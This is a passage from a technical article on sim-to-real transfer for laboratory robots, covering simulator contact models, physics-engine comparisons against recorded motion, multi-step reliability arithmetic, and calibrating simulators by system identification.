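# Sim-to-real transfer in robot manipulation and what it implies for laboratory robots

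## What a robot simulator leaves out

A robot simulator is a computer program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, and what the robot's sensors would register. Roboticists use simulators to train and test policies, which are programs, usually trained neural networks, that turn what a robot senses into its next movement. Running a policy on a physical robot after training or tuning it in simulation is called sim-to-real transfer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), explains that simulation has advantages in scale, safety and cost, because a simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and a failed attempt breaks nothing. But policies that work in simulation often do worse on hardware. Laboratory work is a hard case because it combines liquids, clear glass, soft tubing and tolerances of a millimetre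 or a drop.

### How a simulator steps through time

A simulation runs as a cycle. The simulator gives the policy an observation, such as a rendered camera image and the robot's joint angles, and the policy returns a command. The simulator's physics engine, which computes how bodies move, touch and slide, then calculates the command's effect over a very short interval, and the cycle repeats.

MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, stores the scene as a list of numbers: the time, the position and velocity of everything that can move, and the internal state of some motors. At each time step, according to MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, the engine first uses the positions to find which bodies are touching. It then computes velocity-dependent forces such as damping, adds the forces from the motors, and solves for the contact forces and the resulting accelerations. Finally, it integrates.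 In the simplest scheme, it multiplies acceleration by the length of the time step to update velocity, and velocity by the same length to update position. In PhyBench, a simulated physics laboratory in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the pendulum experiment runs at 240 steps per simulated second, so ten seconds of swinging takes 2,400 steps.

The simulator approximates at every stage. The engine checks for contact only at each time step, usually using simplified shapes. It calculates contact forces by repeatedly improving an estimate, and MuJoCo often stops this process early to save time. Apart from optional sensor noise, the simulation also gives the same outcome whenever the starting state and commands are the same, unlike experiments on a real bench.

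### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Its part for motion has this definition:

G_dyn = E [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Here s is a state of the world, a is an action, and T gives the probabilities of the possible next states. D is any measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and E averages over the states and actions that occur in the real world. A similar expression for sensing compares simulated and real sensor readings in the same state.

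The performance gap belongs to one policy, π:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

J is the policy's expected total reward. Experimenters often replace it with the success rate, the share of attempts that meet the task's stated criterion.

A large reality gap can coexist with a small performance gap, because a policy only has to cope with the differences that affect its task. If a simulator has the friction between gripper and tube rack wrong by half, a policy that squeezes hard enough to hold the rack at either value will succeed in both simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that exact replication of the real world is neither achievable nor necessary. Domain randomization aims for this kind of robustness by training a policy over many simulations with randomly varied physical and visual settings. A fairly accurate simulator can still produce a large performance gap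 if the policy scores well by exploiting one of the simulator's quirks. The performance gap also means little without the success rate, since a policy that fails 95% of the time in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Researchers therefore also measure how well simulated scores track real ones across many policies.

*RoboChemGym* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a small gap between simulated and real performance on chemistry tasks. Its system converts written protocols into arm movements in a simulated laboratory, where its success rate was 89.2% on tasks of three actions, 73.4% on tasks of seven and 52.3% on tasks of eleven. When the team replayed the movements on a real robot, the rates were 85.7%, 69.2% and 54.6%, all within about four percentage points of the simulated rates. However, replaying a stored movement tests motion and contact far more than vision, so the agreement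 is weaker evidence about a policy that has to find the glassware itself.

### Where the differences come from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into four groups: dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

Most simulators simplify dynamics, meaning motion and contact, by treating bodies as perfectly rigid and modeling contact as points with simplified friction. They also need values for mass and friction, which are hard to measure and change with wear and temperature. Pouring is the obvious laboratory example of simplified dynamics. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compares what existing simulators compute. In LabUtopia, a simulated chemistry laboratory, a pour succeeds when the container tilts past a set angle. AutoBio, which covers biology instruments, models liquid as a flat surface that settles without sloshing. Neither simulator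 can register a splash, and LabUtopia's tilt check also can't detect liquid dribbling down the outside of the beaker.

Aggarwal and Welleck had coding agents (language models that write and run programs and revise them from feedback) build more detailed simulations. Their titration scene uses 348,160 liquid particles, each carrying its own chemical species, so that pink appears where the titrant lands and fades as the flask swirls. They also reviewed 18 earlier benchmarks and credit only RGBench, a cloth benchmark, with comparing simulated quantities against real measurements. They were promoting their own alternative, and a benchmark can be useful without such a check, but the count suggests that researchers rarely test simulated liquids against real ones before ranking robots on them.

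Sensing is the second cause of trouble. Simulated depth cameras usually return ideal distances and leave out missing patches, interference from room light, and errors that vary with the surface. A clear glass vial exposes all of these omissions, because light passes through it and bends, and a real depth camera may return the distance to the bench behind the vial. AutoBio includes special rendering for transparent materials, according to *LabDex* (2026), a later laboratory benchmark. However, realistic rendering of glass does not by itself reproduce a depth sensor's errors.

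Simulators commonly simplify actuation, the process that turns a command into movement, by assuming that motors deliver the requested force at once. Real motors lag, their gears have slack, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter commands in ways the user cannot inspect. They differ most from ideal motors in very small, slow movements, and some jitter or do not respond at all near zero speed. Titration depends on such movements, because the robot has to turn a stopcock very slightly and very slowly to stop the flow within one drop of the endpoint, the tolerance in Aggarwal and Welleck's task.

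System design covers everything around the physics, including communication delays, safety stops, control frequencies, and information available in a simulator but not in a laboratory. Of these, timing matters most for language models. In Aggarwal and Welleck's simulations, the physics advances only while the robot carries out a command, so the scene stays still however long a model deliberates. PhyBench's instruments also run on simulated time, regardless of model or network delays. In a real laboratory, a flask being heated keeps getting hotter while the model generates its answer.

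### Kinds of laboratory robot

How much these omissions matter depends on the machine. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that most laboratory automation is still fixed and highly structured. Plate handlers move standard-size plastic plates between known positions, and liquid handlers move a row of pipettes over a grid. Engineers have removed most of the uncertainty in advance, so simulating these systems mostly involves geometry and timing.

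Mobile and dual-arm robots work in less tidy surroundings. A mobile robot carries samples between instruments, some of them designed for people. Dual-arm robots and other manipulators can also serve as workstations. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) traces this development from simple couriers onward, and *TARMAC* (2025) lists vial opening and sample preparation as tasks these robots have taken over. They can run for long periods. For example, *PREVENT* (2025) cites one that worked continuously for eight days. But their workflows are often predefined, and *PREVENT* notes that mobile robotic chemists generally proceed as though everything is going to plan.

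General arms run by learned policies are meant to handle whatever is on the bench. Many use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *DexBioLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for biology laboratories, presents such arms as the flexible alternative to single-task instruments. A general arm faces all four kinds of difference at once, without fixtures to compensate for errors. *Perspective on Utilizing Foundation Models for Laboratory Automation in Materials Research* (2025) also describes general-purpose robots as an ideal final form of automation, but says current robotic hands keep it out of reach.

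The term "self-driving laboratory" can apply to more than one of these types. King uses it for a laboratory that selects, executes and analyses physical experiments by itself within a defined domain. The term describes who makes the decisions, so a self-driving laboratory may consist entirely of fixed automation.

### Where a language model can sit

A language model can enter this arrangement at four levels. At the highest level, it chooses the experiment. Coscientist, reviewed in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), connected GPT-4 to document search, code execution and laboratory automation, and used them to optimise palladium-catalysed coupling reactions. One level down, the model writes the steps. In *RoboChemist* (2025), a vision-language model breaks a chemistry task into parts and monitors the outcome while a separate vision-language-action model moves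 the arm.

At the third level the model writes the code that runs the machines. RoboChemGym does this in simulation. A language model picks from eight ready-made actions, such as pick, pour and stir, and adjusts their parameters after each failure. For physical instruments, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard in August 2026. The standard gives each device a common software driver with simple read and write commands. In one trial Claude nudged a laser, watched the beam through a camera, and repeated this until it had a working method. It then saved the method as a script that aligns the laser without further reasoning. The examples come from Anthropic and its partners, so they are evidence that the approach can work but little evidence of how often it does. The announcement also reports that researchers at Genentech had to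 guide Claude to see that errors in a protein assay came from foaming samples, not software bugs.

At the lowest level, the language model controls the robot's motion directly. Aggarwal and Welleck gave three frontier models two tools, one that returns camera images and joint readings and one that executes a robot command. Each model worked on simulated tasks for up to three hours.

Success at one level is poor evidence of success at another. Choosing a good catalyst involves no contact physics, and a VLA can grip a vial competently without deciding what the vial is for. Zhu and Cai ask researchers to report separately who chooses the goal, who converts it into actions and what the physical controller can do. The reality gap affects the two lower levels directly and the upper ones later, through failed runs and bad data.

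### Reliability over many steps

Laboratory protocols are long, so small failure rates compound. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole protocol succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step protocol succeeds about 36% of the time with 95% success per step, and about 82% of the time with 99%.

Multiplying the success rates of twenty steps at 95% each gives 36% for the whole protocol. This calculation is exact if each rate is measured on runs where all the earlier steps succeeded. Otherwise it assumes that the steps fail independently, and rates measured one step at a time can make the estimate too high or too low. If a flask set down two millimetres off its mark makes the next grasp harder, the true success rate is below 36%. If a badly calibrated camera ruins every step on one day in twenty and no step fails on other days, the success rate is 95% both for each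 step and for the whole protocol.

The RoboChemGym replays roughly fit a constant 95% success rate per action, which predicts 86%, 70% and 57% for tasks of three, seven and eleven actions. The rates measured in simulation were 85.7%, 69.2% and 54.6%. They fall slightly faster than a constant rate would predict, possibly because the longer tasks also involve more objects.

Noticing a failure and trying again changes the arithmetic a great deal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, work out by how much. Software reports its own failures, through error messages and exit codes, whereas a gripper that closes on air reports nothing, so the robot needs a separate evaluator to judge each attempt. Let α be the probability that the evaluator judges correctly and k the number of attempts allowed. A step then succeeds with probability

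p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

and r is the chance that an attempt leads to another one. Applied to twenty steps, the formula gives these success rates for the whole protocol:

| Success per step | No checking | Two attempts, perfect evaluator | Two attempts, 90% accurate evaluator | Five attempts, 90% accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 60% | 89% |
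| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 77% | 98% |

With a perfect evaluator, one retry makes up for most of the weaker robot's failures. With a 90% accurate evaluator and one retry, the better robot does worse than with no checking, because the formula counts a step as lost when the evaluator wrongly rejects good work on the last attempt. An accuracy of 90% is realistic. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of failures in chemistry robots, reports that its own trained model detects failures with 90.83% accuracy in environments like those it was trained in. Using the model as a live supervisor raised task success by 4 to 16 percentage points, a useful gain but well short of what the formula predicts for a robot that succeeds at 95% of its steps.

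Part of the shortfall may come from a second independence assumption, that each retry has the same chance of success regardless of earlier attempts. Wang and colleagues consider this conservative, since a good system diagnoses what went wrong and adjusts. But some laboratory steps cannot be repeated, such as a pour that spilled the only sample. The evaluator may also mistake a correct dispense for a failure, in which case the robot adds the reagent twice and the formula counts the second addition as a success.

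## Physics engines compared with each other and with recorded motion

Most steps in a laboratory protocol involve contact, such as gripping a vial, sliding a tube into a rack or turning a cap on its thread. Physics engines compute contact from a few idealised rules, and they differ in which rules they relax to save time. Researchers have measured the effect of these differences by running the same scene in several engines and by comparing simulated motion with recordings of real objects.

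### How an engine computes contact

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out the usual rules for rigid bodies. Solid bodies may not overlap. Where they touch, each can push the other but not pull it, and the push disappears once they separate. If λ_N is the pushing force at a contact and c_N is the speed at which the surfaces move apart, then

λ_N ≥ 0,  c_N ≥ 0,  λ_N · c_N = 0

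Friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force λ_T to a fixed fraction of the push:

‖λ_T‖ ≤ μ λ_N

μ is the friction coefficient. The allowed contact forces fill a cone, called the friction cone, around the line perpendicular to the surface. The surfaces stick as long as a force inside the cone is enough to prevent sliding. Once they slide, the force lies on the cone's edge, and its component along the surface opposes the motion.

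At each time step, the engine has to find forces that obey these rules at every contact at once. This is called a complementarity problem because either the force or the separation speed must be zero at each contact. The exact problem is hard to solve, so engines simplify it.

ODE, Bullet and PhysX, which were first built for games and animation, have commonly replaced the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid. This makes the equations linear, but friction then depends on direction. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, friction can be 41% stronger towards a corner of the pyramid than towards the middle of a face. In their test, a cube launched straight along a plane drifted sideways. MuJoCo and recent versions of Drake keep the round cone but allow a contact force between surfaces that are moving apart. A sliding object then hovers above the surface by Δt · μ · v,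 where Δt is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and v the sliding speed. A tube sliding at 10 cm/s with μ = 0.5 and a 2-millisecond step would hover 0.1 mm above the surface.

Soft contact replaces the ban on overlap with a spring and a damper. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, give the formula from the version of Drake they tested:

f = k δ (1 + b δ̇)

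Here δ is the depth of overlap, δ̇ the rate at which it grows, k the stiffness and b the damping. With k = 10,800 N/m, the value they fitted for an acrylic cube on a wooden table, a finger pressing with 5 N sinks 0.46 mm into the object. A stiffer spring reduces the overlap but requires shorter time steps. With the simple integration scheme described earlier, the longest stable step is 2√(m/k), ignoring damping. That is 3.8 milliseconds for a 40 g vial on this spring, and 0.12 milliseconds if the spring is a thousand times stiffer. MuJoCo also softens its contacts. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that this softening has no physical basis and serves to make the problem easier to solve. The softening also applies to friction, and enough of it makes an object creep when it should stick.

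The choice of contact solver and collision geometry also matters. Many engines solve contacts one at a time, looping over them until the errors are small or the number of loops reaches a cap. This works badly when a heavy body presses on a light one. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the one-at-a-time solvers hit the cap and produced unrealistic motion, while solvers that treat all contacts together handled the stack. The standard algorithms for finding contacts work only on convex shapes (shapes without hollows), so an engine has to build a beaker or a rack from many convex pieces.

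### Holding a vial between two fingers

The effect of friction on a grasp is easy to work out by hand. Take a filled vial with a mass of 40 g, held upright between two fingers that press horizontally with force N each. Its weight is 0.040 × 9.81 = 0.39 N. Each finger can supply at most μN of upward friction, so the vial stays put if

2μN ≥ 0.39 N

If the simulator has μ = 0.4, each finger needs to press with at least 0.49 N to hold the vial. A policy trained there might settle on 0.6 N, which is 22% more than it needs and enough to lift the vial with an upward acceleration of 2 m/s².

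If the real coefficient is 0.3, a quarter lower than the simulated value, perhaps because the glass is wet, the fingers can supply only 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 N. This is less than the vial's weight, so the robot drops a vial that it held securely in simulation. If friction stays at its limit, the vial accelerates downwards at about 0.8 m/s² and slips 10 cm in half a second.

Approximating the friction cone as a pyramid can hide the failure. With μ = 0.3, an engine whose pyramid has a corner pointing straight up allows 0.51 N of friction and holds the vial. If the pyramid is rotated by 45 degrees, the same vial falls.

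Squeezing harder solves the problem here, as it did for the tube rack in the previous section. At 5 N per finger, the vial stays up with any friction coefficient above 0.04. Friction errors matter more when the robot has to grip lightly, as with a thin-walled tube, or when the object is meant to slide.

### Comparing engines with each other

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran identical models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. Their models included a 35-joint arm and hand gripping a capsule, a falling humanoid, a swinging chain, and 27 capsules dropped on the floor. They first simulated each model with a time step of 1/64 millisecond, then lengthened the step and measured how far the motion departed from the same engine's short-step result.

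MuJoCo deviated least from its own reference, by orders of magnitude. It was also the fastest engine on the grasping test, at 6,500 steps per second against 6,000 for ODE and 2,900 for Bullet. On the test with 27 capsules, the sort of scene found in games, ODE was more than six times faster than MuJoCo. The three researchers acknowledge that they developed MuJoCo, and the engines have changed a great deal since these tests. Deviation from an engine's own reference also measures only integration error, so an engine with the wrong law of friction can get a perfect score if it applies that law consistently.

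Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the competing contact methods inside one program, so that any difference in the results came from the method. They then simulated a four-legged robot with the same controller under each one. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck, and the choice of method hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the feet slipped, and the speeds differed more. Walking is very different from handling test tubes, but the distinction between sticking and slipping applies to both. A firmly held vial sticks, while a tube going into a rack slides along the wall, so engines' results are more likely to differ for the insertion than for the grasp.

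### Comparing engines with recorded motion

A comparison with recordings can also catch errors in the model itself. For *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) had a six-joint arm perform three movements while 24 cameras tracked it to within a millimetre. The arm rotated one joint, moved two joints back and forth, and pushed an 88 g plastic cube across a table. They ran each movement 20 times and repeated it in three simulators, which together offered five physics engines. They left most settings at their defaults to see what results a non-expert would get.

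On the single-joint movement, Vortex, Newton (an older engine, unrelated to the Newton released in 2025) and Bullet followed the real arm most closely, though Bullet did so in only one of the two simulators that used it. ODE was unstable, and no engine brought the simulated arm to rest exactly where the real one stopped. When the arm moved two joints, MuJoCo was the only engine in which it reached its targets against gravity, but Newton and Vortex had the lowest total error. The researchers concluded that simulators reproduce the arm's own motion well but not its interaction with objects. A follow-up paper, *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (Collins, McVicar and colleagues, 2019), provides recordings and scoring measures so that others can test their own simulators.

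Acosta and colleagues recorded harder impacts, using 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned friction, stiffness and damping separately for Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet to match the tosses as closely as possible. They measured a real friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface until the cube slid.

| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
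|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The position errors range from 1.4 to 2.5 cm, which Acosta and colleagues consider good agreement for a tumbling cube. They found that a wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. These are best-case figures for each engine because the same tosses were used for tuning and scoring. The largest errors occurred when the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one slid.

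The friction column is more troubling for laboratory work. To reproduce the motion of the same acrylic on the same wood, the three engines needed coefficients that differ by a factor of 3.6. The fitted coefficient therefore partly compensates for other errors in the engine and may not be valid elsewhere. If the vial in the earlier example had a real coefficient of 0.18, each finger would need to press with 1.09 N. An engineer who used Bullet's 0.36 as the real value would set the grip at 0.54 N and drop the vial. The calibration section covers how to fit these parameters.

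Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, found something similar for simpler planar impacts. They fitted six common contact models to recorded collisions and concluded that the best-fitting parameters are hard to interpret physically. They also estimated an upper bound on how well any rigid-body model could perform on their task, however it was tuned.

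Real impacts are not fully repeatable either. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studies impacts in which all the contact points should touch at once, such as two flat surfaces meeting. In practice one edge lands slightly before another, and the vibration that follows differs each time. This makes a direct comparison of simulated and measured velocities unsuitable, so the study instead measures the control effort needed to correct the robot's motion after impact. Setting a flat-bottomed flask on a bench involves the same variation, so any comparison needs many repetitions.

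### PhysX, MuJoCo and the newer engines

Robotics has since moved largely to engines that run on graphics processors, many of which use older physics under new names. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which introduces a new engine of its own, MJX and MuJoCo Warp are ports of MuJoCo, while Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim use PhysX. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes the rigid-body part of Genesis, released shortly before, as similar to MJX. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of learning methods for robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) found no paper from before 2025 that used Isaac Sim or the related Isaac Lab. Three papers from 2025 did, against nine that used the older Isaac Gym, and in the part of 2026 that the survey covers the count was four against two. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) notes that CoppeliaSim supports several physics engines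 and that results vary between them. It also lists sensitivity to solver settings on precision tasks as a weakness of Isaac Sim. None of the studies described here checks Genesis or the 2025 Newton engine against recorded motion.

The most detailed recent comparison covers PhysX and MuJoCo. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated a failure in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX. A policy would place a can correctly in a basket and let go, and the can would shoot out at up to 22 m/s, which the benchmark counted as the policy's failure. The team recorded every physics step and replayed each episode exactly, changing one setting at a time. On the five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an ejection. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the true positions of the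 objects, failed in the same way.

The can was thrown out of the basket because of a size threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. When the engine calculates the distance between two shapes, it builds small triangles and discards any smaller than about 1.7 cm² as degenerate. Small pieces of the basket wall fell below this threshold, so the engine calculated that the can had sunk about 2 cm into the wall when the two were typically 15 mm apart. It then removed the false overlap in a single step, which pushed the can out. PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to about 0.06 mm², and the policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. On 39 other tasks the change made almost no difference, with 719 successes in 780 attempts compared with 721 before.

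Zhou and colleagues also tested how the engines separate overlapping objects. They placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, with no robot present. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can out 91% of the time, while MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over many steps, did so 5% of the time. Part of the difference came from the settings. Shortening MuJoCo's correction time from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised its rate to 42%, and capping the speed at which PhysX separates objects at 0.1 m/s reduced its rate to zero. More solver iterations, which normally improve accuracy, made PhysX throw the can almost twice as fast.

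MuJoCo scenes also had errors. In LIBERO, a popular MuJoCo benchmark, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions put objects inside the table or floor, by up to 38 mm. MuJoCo pushed them out before the policy began to move the robot, and the scores barely changed. On most of the benchmarks in the audit, the artifacts changed the overall success rate by less than three percentage points. The distortion was large only where thin-walled containers were common, as they are in laboratories.

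### What agreement between engines establishes

Disagreement between engines shows that at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can also use a second engine to filter results from the first. Collins and colleagues (2018) describe a project that evolved movements for a small humanoid in one simulator, then used another to discard those that exploited unrealistic physics. The remaining movements did better on the real robot, after some human adjustment.

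Agreement between engines is weaker evidence, especially when the engines have much in common. A policy that works in both MJX and Genesis has passed two versions of similar contact physics. Success in both MuJoCo and PhysX is stronger evidence because they handle friction and overlap differently, but both normally treat objects as rigid and use Coulomb friction.

Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, and found what is probably an error shared by both engines. Both reproduced most of the landing well, but when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both made its body twist more than it really did. This is probably because both represent contact as isolated points, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting. Comparing the engines only with each other would have suggested that the extra twist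 was real.

Two fingertips modelled as single points can't stop a vial from swinging around the line between them, but soft pads can. A policy trained only on point contacts might learn to avoid off-centre grips that would work well with soft pads.

### Racks, tubes, caps and septa

Putting a tube into a rack combines most of these problems. If the tube is 16 mm wide and the hole 17 mm, the gap is 0.5 mm on each side. Because the hole isn't convex, the engine has to build it from flat-sided pieces. If eight flat walls replace the circle, with their corners on it, the middle of each wall is 8.5 × cos(22.5°) = 7.85 mm from the centre, so the tube, with its 8 mm radius, no longer fits. Sixteen walls leave a gap of 0.34 mm instead of 0.5 mm. Soft contact can introduce an error of similar size that makes the fit looser, since a 5 N push produced an overlap of 0.46 mm in the earlier example.

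Whether the tube jams depends on friction. A slightly tilted tube touches the hole at two points, on opposite sides and at different heights. It can wedge if the line between those points lies inside both friction cones, which happens when the tube has gone in by less than about μ times its diameter. For a 16 mm tube, that is the first 4.8 mm at μ = 0.3 and the first 6.4 mm at μ = 0.4. Once the tube is wedged, many combinations of opposing forces would hold it still. Le Lidec and colleagues showed that solvers working one contact at a time return an arbitrary combination, with spurious forces that stretch or squeeze the object. A policy that relies on force sensing to detect a jam may therefore train on forces that have no physical meaning.

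Racks have thin walls made of small parts, like the basket in RoboTwin. Zhou and colleagues recorded a similar ejection on RoboDojo, another PhysX benchmark, where a tube flew off at 4.3 m/s. They haven't traced the cause of the false contacts there. A low success rate on a simulated rack could therefore be due to the engine as much as the policy, so the replays are worth checking for objects that move suddenly after release.

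None of these comparisons includes a screw cap or a septum, the rubber disc that seals a vial and lets a needle through, so the following is inferred from the engines' models. An engine would have to build the thin spiral of a screw thread from many small convex pieces. A real cap stays closed because its plastic and liner are slightly compressed, but simulated rigid bodies don't compress. The force holding a simulated cap in place would instead come from how the engine corrects overlaps between bodies, so the torque needed to open it would depend on solver settings.

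A septum is harder still to simulate, because a needle has to pass through it and the no-overlap rule forbids that. The simulator's builder must either switch off contact between needle and septum or add a soft material that can tear. With contact switched off, the simulation can still test whether the robot aims the needle at the right spot, but not how hard the robot must push, whether the needle bends, or whether the vial lifts off the bench when the needle comes out.

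## Calibrating a simulator to a real robot

Every contact model in the previous section needs values for friction, stiffness or damping, and the best-fitting values differed between physics engines. System identification estimates such parameters from a real system's recorded behaviour. It works best for the robot arm, whose equations engineers know well. Parameters for the objects the arm touches are harder to estimate, and a laboratory changes those objects far more often than it changes the arm.

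### Fitting the arm

Engineers first excite the robot, which means moving it so that every unknown parameter affects the motion. They record the joint angles and motor torques, then choose the parameter values that bring the model's predictions closest to the recording. Finally, they test those values on movements they didn't use in the fit.

For a rigid arm, the fitting step has an exact solution. The joint torques τ obey

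τ = M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) + f(q̇)

Here q is the list of joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations. M describes the arm's inertia, C the centrifugal and related forces, g gravity and f friction. The angles enter through sines and cosines, but the unknown quantities, suitably grouped, enter only as multipliers. This allows a simpler form:

τ = Y(q, q̇, q̈) φ

Y contains measured quantities and φ the unknown parameters. Stacking the rows from every recorded instant gives one tall matrix Y and one long list of torques τ. The values that minimise the sum of squared torque errors are then

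φ̂ = (YᵀY)⁻¹ Yᵀ τ

For a single joint that lifts a forearm, the equation is τ = I q̈ + b q̇ + c · sign(q̇) + m l g cos q. The unknowns are the inertia I, two friction terms b and c, and the product of the forearm's mass m and the distance l from the joint to its centre of mass. Suppose the motor needs 6.0 N·m to raise the forearm slowly through the horizontal and 4.0 N·m to lower it at the same speed. Friction opposes the motion in both directions, so gravity accounts for 5.0 N·m and friction for 1.0 N·m. A recording of the upward pass alone gives only the 6.0 N·m total, which many combinations of gravity and friction could produce, so YᵀY has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. No movement of this joint can separate m from l, but simulating the joint doesn't require separate values, because its motion depends only on their product.

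### Offline replay error

No such formula exists for most objects in contact, so engineers try many parameter values and keep those with the smallest error. A common measure is the offline replay error. The simulator starts from the real starting state and runs the recorded actions without any correction along the way. Aljalbout and colleagues define the error as

E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

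where T is the number of recorded instants and s is the state at each one.

Suppose a robot pushes a vial along the bench and releases it at 0.3 m/s. The real friction coefficient is 0.30, and a camera records the vial's position three times after release.

| Run | 0.05 s | 0.10 s | 0.15 s | Replay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real vial | 11.3 mm | 15.3 mm | 15.3 mm | |
| Simulation, μ = 0.20 | 12.5 mm | 20.2 mm | 22.9 mm | 28 mm² |
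| Simulation, μ = 0.25 | 11.9 mm | 17.7 mm | 18.3 mm | 5.2 mm² |
| Simulation, μ = 0.30 | 11.3 mm | 15.3 mm | 15.3 mm | 0 |

A search would settle on a friction coefficient of 0.30, although camera noise would keep the error above zero. With this value, the simulator predicts that a vial released at 0.5 m/s will slide 42 mm. If the real vial stops after 36 mm, a single friction coefficient does not describe this surface, and further tuning on the slower slide would not have revealed the problem.

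Aljalbout and colleagues treat a high replay error as a strong sign of a large reality gap. A low error is weaker evidence of a small gap, because it covers only the states in the recording. Contact can also inflate the error. If a simulated gripper arrives 2 mm off and misses a cap that the real one caught, the rest of the replay diverges from the recording, even if the simulated physics is nearly right.

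### Parameters that a movement cannot separate

A vial's mass can't be estimated from how it slides to a stop, because it slows down at μg whatever it weighs. Pushing it at constant speed gives only the product of μ and m, since the required force is μmg. That force is 0.12 N for both a 40 g vial with μ = 0.3 and a 60 g vial with μ = 0.2. A policy trained with the wrong pair would still push the vial well, but it would then have to lift 0.59 N after training on 0.39 N, or the reverse.

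A harder push distinguishes the two, because the acceleration is F/m − μg. With 0.24 N, the lighter vial accelerates at 3.1 m/s² and the heavier one at 2.0 m/s². A laboratory can also weigh the vial, which leaves only the friction to estimate.

### Fitting a distribution of values

Many parameter values often fit the same recording, so some methods estimate a distribution instead of a single best value. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such method, SimOpt. It starts with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the simulator's parameters and trains a policy on simulations drawn from it. The real robot runs that policy three times. SimOpt then runs the same policy in thousands of simulations with different parameters, compares each with the real runs, and shifts the distribution towards the closest matches. It limits the size of each shift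 to keep the distribution near the settings in which the policy trained. The cycle then repeats with a new policy.

In tests on real robots, one arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole. It missed at first, came close after one calibration cycle, and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts after two. A second arm had to open a drawer, but at first one finger pushed so hard on the handle that the gripper opened. After one cycle, it opened the drawer in all 20 attempts. Calibration used only six real runs for the peg and three for the drawer, but training used a cluster of 64 graphics processors.

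The team compared SimOpt with ordinary domain randomization only in simulation. When the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the policy learned to open the drawer. At 10 cm, it learned only to reach the handle. The fitted values also showed that extra damping could offset extra give in the robot's joints, a trade-off like the one between mass and friction.

A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it represents two quite different explanations poorly. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, used Bayesian inference to allow several peaks. Bayes' rule gives the probability of parameters θ after observing a movement x:

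p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

p(θ) expresses what the engineers believed beforehand. A simulator can produce x from θ but has no formula for p(x | θ). BayesSim avoids the need for one by simulating many values of θ and training a network to predict the distribution of θ from a movement. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, the result had several peaks, because a light, long pole moved much like a heavy, short one.

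Ramos and colleagues did not test the method on hardware. Their "real" recordings came from the same simulator with its parameters hidden, so some setting always reproduced them exactly. Recordings from a real bench might not match any setting exactly, and the method could return a narrow distribution around a wrong value that compensates for physics missing from the simulator.

Their simulated tests do show that calibration matters when the robot can't correct its course. A robot that could adjust as it pushed an object to a target did well after training over a wide range of friction values. A robot that had only one attempt to slide the object did poorly after the same training, but did better when the training values were clustered around the true friction.

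### Choosing movements that reveal the parameters

The recordings so far came from whatever the robot was already doing. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, trained a separate policy whose only purpose was to make informative movements. They scored these movements by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the motion depends on the unknown parameters. If f_θ(s, a) is the predicted next state and σ the size of the random noise, then

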